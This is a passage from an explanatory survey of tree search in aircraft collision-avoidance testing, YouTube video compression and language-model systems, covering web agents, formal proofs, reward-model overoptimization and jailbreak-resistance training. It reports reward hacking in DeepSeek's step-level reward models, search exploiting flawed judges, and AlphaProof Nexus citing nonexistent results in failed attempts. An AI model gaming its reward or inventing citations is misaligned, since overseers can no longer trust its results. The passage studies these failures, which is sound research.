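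The researchers had ACAS X only as a finished program whose internal state they couldn't read or reset, so the search controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so each node in the tree is a list of seeds. There are too many seeds to try them all at every node, so the search adds new ones gradually as it revisits a node.

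At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring encounter it has seen. One encounter is enough here because engineers can replay it and study what went wrong, whereas a planner shouldn't rely on one lucky result.

| Test | Starting situations | Situations where the search found a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
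| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions in the two-aircraft test. The search deliberately steered encounters towards near collisions, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the risk with ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000, a fifth lower than with TCAS.

Several failures depended on timing. For example, two aircraft could swap altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, leaving the one told to climb below the other. The search also found cases where three aircraft all received conflicting messages and the same vertical speed to follow, so they got closer without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The comparison with TCAS also showed that ACAS X waits longer before issuing an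 instruction, which avoids needless alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending steeply.

The study contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted in September 2018.

Simulator errors usually do less harm in stress testing than in planning. If a stress test produces an unrealistic crash because of such an error, engineers have to inspect it, but no aircraft is in danger. Lee and colleagues found cases where an aircraft suddenly swerved vertically towards another, and judged them even rarer in reality than in the simulator, which left out the early warnings that pilots receive. An unrealistic crash would do more harm if the designers changed the system to prevent it, since instructing pilots earlier would also mean more needless instructions.

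The simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal accidents caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction. A search that finds nothing may also have missed failures that the simulator could produce.

### Video compression at YouTube

MuZero, DeepMind's program that searches in a learned model, has been used commercially to compress video. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes training it to choose a compression setting from 0 to 255 for each frame. A lower setting gives a better picture but uses more data. The program had to make the picture as good as possible while keeping the average data rate, or bitrate, below a target. This requires planning, because data used on a quiet opening can't be used on a fast-moving ending.

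The researchers first tried an adjustable penalty for exceeding the target, similar to those in some of the risk-limited planners. This worked badly because the right penalty differs between videos and targets. They then based MuZero's reward on a comparison with its own past results on the same video and target. The reward was +1 for doing better and −1 for doing worse, and picture quality counted only when neither the new result nor the past average exceeded the target.

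They compared two versions of MuZero with the standard controller in libvpx, a widely used video encoder, on 3,062 five-second clips:

| Controller | Average data saved at equal quality | Encodings over the limit | Over the limit by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | n/a | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| MuZero | 4.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| MuZero, also rewarded for using less data | 6.3% | 16.1% | 2.3% |

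These savings use a quality measure based on pixel errors, the same measure MuZero learned to improve. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect how good a video looks to people, the savings were only 0.5% and 1.9%. The savings therefore depend considerably on how engineers define quality.

In this evaluation, MuZero's trained policy network chose the settings without search, because searching for every frame would have taken too long in use. During training, MuZero had run 200 simulations per decision. The results therefore support search as a way of training a policy, but they are not evidence about using search when decisions are made.

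DeepMind later used MuZero on some of YouTube's live traffic and reported that it reduced bitrate by an average of 4% at launch across a diverse set of videos (Google DeepMind, 2023). In a separate post that month, the company said it had extended the work to how the encoder groups frames and refers from one to another (Google DeepMind, 2023).

This is a live deployment that tests generalisation. The program has to handle completely new videos, whereas a board game has a single known environment (Google DeepMind, 2022). But mistakes do little harm. A bad setting produces a blurry frame or a file that is too large, and the encoder can measure both as soon as it finishes. The original video still exists, so the company can compress it again or return to the standard controller.

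### Missing measurements

There seems to be no published accident rate for driverless vehicles that use tree search. Tomov and colleagues road-tested MCTS-based planners for 384 miles, with a safety driver to prevent collisions. Even if no safety driver had been present, 384 crash-free miles would rule out only crash rates above about one per 128 miles, at 95% confidence. Showing that a planner crashes less than once per 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 crash-free miles.

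It is also hard to tell how much search contributed. The clearest comparison, by Peridis and colleagues, was in simulation. In the road tests, DriveIRL and TreeIRL differed in more than the search. Mandhane and colleagues compared MuZero with a conventional controller, not with a network trained without search. Researchers seem to have tested the robust and risk-limited versions of MCTS only in software, so there is no road evidence that those protections reduce accidents.

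A more informative experiment would use the same car, routes and control software, and turn the search on for some trips and off for others without telling the safety drivers which. It should include lane changes and merging, where the planner's assumptions about other drivers are most likely to be wrong.

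## Tree search in language-model systems

Since 2023, researchers have also combined tree search with language models, so that an action can be a sentence, a step in a proof or a click on a web page. The search works much as it does in Go, but the same language model often proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them, so a single flaw in the model can affect all three steps.

### Too many possible actions

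A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^360 possible passages of 72 tokens, as many as there are possible games of Go. Almost all of them are nonsense, so the program has the language model generate a few continuations and makes each one a branch.

The language model therefore guides the search as AlphaGo's policy prior does, but it also limits which options the search can consider. PUCT eventually tries a move with a low prior, whereas a continuation that the model never proposes isn't in the tree.

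Designers also have to decide how much text counts as one action. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS while training a reasoning model, allows 256 tokens per node and 16,384 in total, so a path can be about 64 nodes long. Longer nodes leave fewer places to branch, which makes the search less likely to find a correct solution.

When a program searches for a solution to a maths problem, it can predict the effect of each action exactly, because an action only adds a sentence to the text. There is therefore no model error, and the difficulty is judging whether the reasoning is right. On the web, the result of a click depends on the site, so a program that plans ahead also has to predict what the site will do.

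### Language Agent Tree Search

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, apply MCTS to answering questions, writing programs and shopping online. Each node stores the task, the actions so far and the responses to them. The search repeats six operations:

1. Selection: this works as in UCT.
2. Expansion: the language model proposes several actions, usually five. The program carries out each one and records the response, such as a search result or a new page.
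3. Evaluation: the same language model scores each new node. The program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Simulation: the program continues from the highest-scoring node until the task ends.
5. Backpropagation: this also works as in UCT.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the language model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the program includes in later prompts.

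On 100 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and actions without a tree. Taking the best of 250 ReAct attempts raised this to 42%, while tree search with 50 attempts reached 63%. Tree search accuracy fell to 37% without the language model's scores.

However, the test environment told the program whether each answer was correct, which a real user asking a question couldn't do. The programming benchmark is more realistic because the language model wrote its own tests to guide the search. Tree search solved 84% of the programming problems, compared with 57% for ReAct.

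### Undoing an action or imagining it

Language Agent Tree Search carries out each action in the environment itself rather than in a simulator, then returns to an earlier state to try another. With text, the program only has to restore the earlier version, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments can't be returned to an earlier state. In their shopping benchmark, an attempt ends with a purchase, and the program can make up to 30 attempts. In a real shop, it might order many wrong items before finding the right one.

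A web agent can avoid this by predicting the result of a click before making it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes such an agent, WebDreamer. A language model proposes several actions and describes the page each would lead to. The agent scores these predicted outcomes, carries out the best first action, looks at the real page and plans again.

This reintroduces model error. Suppose the agent is exploring how to cancel a hotel booking, and the language model predicts that clicking "cancel" will open a confirmation page. If the site cancels immediately instead, the agent has taken an irreversible step that looked harmless in its simulation.

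*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) tested such predictions by giving language models a page and an action and asking which of two similar pages came next. The models of the time could not answer reliably. But they chose better among ten possible actions when they saw the result of each, so the approach can work if the predictions are good. Current models are much stronger and would probably predict better.

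*WebSynthesis* (2025) still considers planning on live websites unreliable because such planning depends heavily on how realistic the simulator is. It instead runs MCTS inside a learned simulator of websites to produce training examples. A wrong prediction there can't cause a real form to be submitted, but the agent can learn something false from it.

There seems to be no good public measurement of how well current models predict which actions can't be undone. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because if one click in 200 is irreversible, a model that treats every click as reversible is right 99.5% of the time but misses every irreversible click.

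An agent that must pick from a list of actions will pick a bad one if every action on the list is bad, even if its predictions are accurate. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) addresses this by having a judge explain what is wrong with each predicted result, then giving the explanations to the language model so it can propose new actions. But the agent predicts only one step ahead, so it can miss harm that appears after the second click. A fixed rule requiring the user's approval before any payment or deletion would not depend on these predictions.

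### When an exact checker decides

In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language designed for such checking. According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, the system is based on AlphaZero, with proof steps in place of moves. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equal to a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024).

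AlphaProof's network can misjudge a step and waste computing time, but unless Lean has a bug, it will reject any invalid proof, however long the search runs. The remaining danger is that the formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines language models with Lean and can also use AlphaProof. It solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. In two cases, it first proved a statement that used the wrong definition of "density", so the proof was valid but did not solve the intended problem. After the team corrected the statements, the system proved them too.

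The team also used a language model to translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. This check can catch a wrong definition of the sequence but not a mistranslated conjecture, so people also reviewed the results and confirmed 44 new proofs.

AlphaProof Nexus also uses imperfect judges. Lean only reports whether a proof is complete, so language models rank the unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a formula similar to AlphaZero's then chooses which to develop. This is safe because a bad ranking wastes money but can't make Lean accept a false proof.

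In its failed attempts, the system often moved the hardest part of a problem into an unproved helper statement, and sometimes it cited "established" results that didn't exist. A judge reading an informal proof might have accepted these, but Lean marked them as unproved.

### When more search satisfies only the judge

Most tasks have no exact checker, so the program may rely on a few software tests, another language model, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. More search then finds more good answers, but also more answers that score higher than they should.

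Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then generated n answers to each prompt, chose the one a small model rated highest, and scored it with the large model.

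As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's "true" score rose and then fell. The improvement in the true score followed

d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The constants α and β depend on the small model and its training data. If the true score peaks at 100 answers, about a quarter of the improvement is gone by 10,000 answers and all of it by about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

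The optimizer's curse alone would not explain the decline. If true scores and errors were independent and normally distributed, choosing answers with higher predicted scores would still improve the true score, though by less than predicted. The decline suggests that the small models made especially large errors on the answers they rated highest. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. But the "true" judge was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't show at what point people would have noticed a decline.

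A pass-or-fail judge causes a different problem, which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examine in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests, but some programs that pass still contain bugs. More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of being accepted and a probability a of being both accepted and correct. If the system makes N attempts and submits a random accepted answer, it succeeds with probability

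(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

This can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table shows what happens if the judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The language model solves an easy task on 20% of attempts and a hard one on 1%:

| Attempts | Easy task: correct answer submitted | Easy task: wrong answer submitted | Hard task: correct answer submitted | Hard task: wrong answer submitted |
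|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 58% | 23% | 4% | 40% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 8% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 9% | 91% |

On the hard task, extra attempts mostly turn "no answer" into a wrong answer. If half the tasks are of each kind, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is two, even if attempts take no time or compute.

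Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on real programming tasks, using a much larger set of hidden tests to find the bugs. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero when the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one. Weaker language models produced more faulty programs that passed the tests, so in many cases even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model.

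Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges will accept it about 90% of the time. A majority vote improves precision only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Majority voting lowered the precision the system could reach on those maths problems, but not on a set of science questions.

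### When the judge steers the search

A judge can do more damage when it also decides which unfinished answers to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by comparing beam search with plain sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. At each step, the model writes eight continuations of each one, and the judge chooses which to keep.

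They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. The table shows beam search's lead over plain sampling in percentage points, using a judge trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer:

| Difficulty of maths problem | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
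| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

When only one finished solution was generated, the judge helped by discarding early mistakes. When 32 were generated, plain sampling produced a wider range of solutions, while beam search often discarded the correct ones. In 77% to 89% of beam search's failures, the judge had at some step discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. The results were worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people would most want search to help.

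These figures don't show that plain sampling would give users better answers, because something still has to pick the correct solution out of the 32, which can be hard. On one set of maths problems in Iyengar's data, a small language model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems after many attempts, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

MCTS may degrade less than beam search, because it can return to a branch that the judge first rated poorly. But it would still use the judge's scores to choose which branches to explore. Yu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, so stronger judges might delay the point at which search falls behind.

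### Using tree search to train safer models

Tree search can also provide training data, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to train language models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as research for a film.

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model then ran MCTS on a set of training prompts, with each node holding one step of reasoning. At the end of each rollout, the model rated its own answer for safety (S) and helpfulness (H), each from −1 to 1. The reward was

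S × H + 2S

A fully safe answer scores between 1 and 3, depending on how helpful it is. A fully unsafe one scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it effectively helps with the harmful request. The researchers then trained the model to prefer reasoning steps with high values in the tree over alternatives with low values, and repeated the process twice.

The main test was StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are averages over two kinds of jailbreak:

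| Stage | StrongReject score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 |
| After training on GPT-4o's reasoning | 0.65 |
| After one round of tree search | 0.70 |
| After two rounds | 0.80 |
| After three rounds | 0.88 |
| With beam search when answering | 0.94 |

On another measure of helpfulness, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 26% to 39%.

About half of the improvement to 0.88 came before any tree search. The second and third rounds also added jailbreak prompts to the training data, which probably explains part of the rest. When the researchers used all the prompts in a single round, the score reached only 0.73, so repeating the process helped too. But they didn't compare tree search with plain sampling from the same model, so it is unclear how much MCTS itself contributed.

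The choice of judges is another weakness. During training, the model judged its own safety, so if it failed to recognise a disguised request as harmful, the search would reward it for helping. GPT-4o wrote the first set of reasoning and also graded the StrongReject responses, so any systematic errors in its judgement could have affected both the training and the test.

### How common tree search is

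DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1 but abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company divided answers into steps, used a value model to guide the search for good answers, and trained both the value model and the model that generated the answers on the results. Text has so many possible continuations that the researchers had to limit how far each node could expand, and the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guided every step of the search, but it was hard to train it to judge small steps accurately. AlphaGo's value network kept improving with training, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text.

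DeepSeek also tried reward models that score individual steps, but found that they inevitably led to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to get high scores without reasoning better. It relied mainly on checking final answers instead. DeepSeek says its failures don't prove these methods can't work, and that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists.

Cost is another obstacle. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) ran MCTS on a maths problem using complete rollouts instead of a value model. A single tree could use 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and take half an hour.

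Developers of the leading models publish too little for outsiders to count how many use explicit tree search in 2026, but what they do publish suggests it is uncommon outside specialised systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialised systems towards simple loops, in which a language model writes something, a checker reports the errors and the model tries again.

After the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine Erdős problems, its developers tried simpler systems on them. A loop using only the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved all nine, while AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The loop also solved none with smaller language models, so the strength of the language model seems to have mattered more than the search method. The full system, which can call AlphaProof, was two to five times cheaper than the simple loop on two of the problems, but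 cost about twice as much on most of the others.
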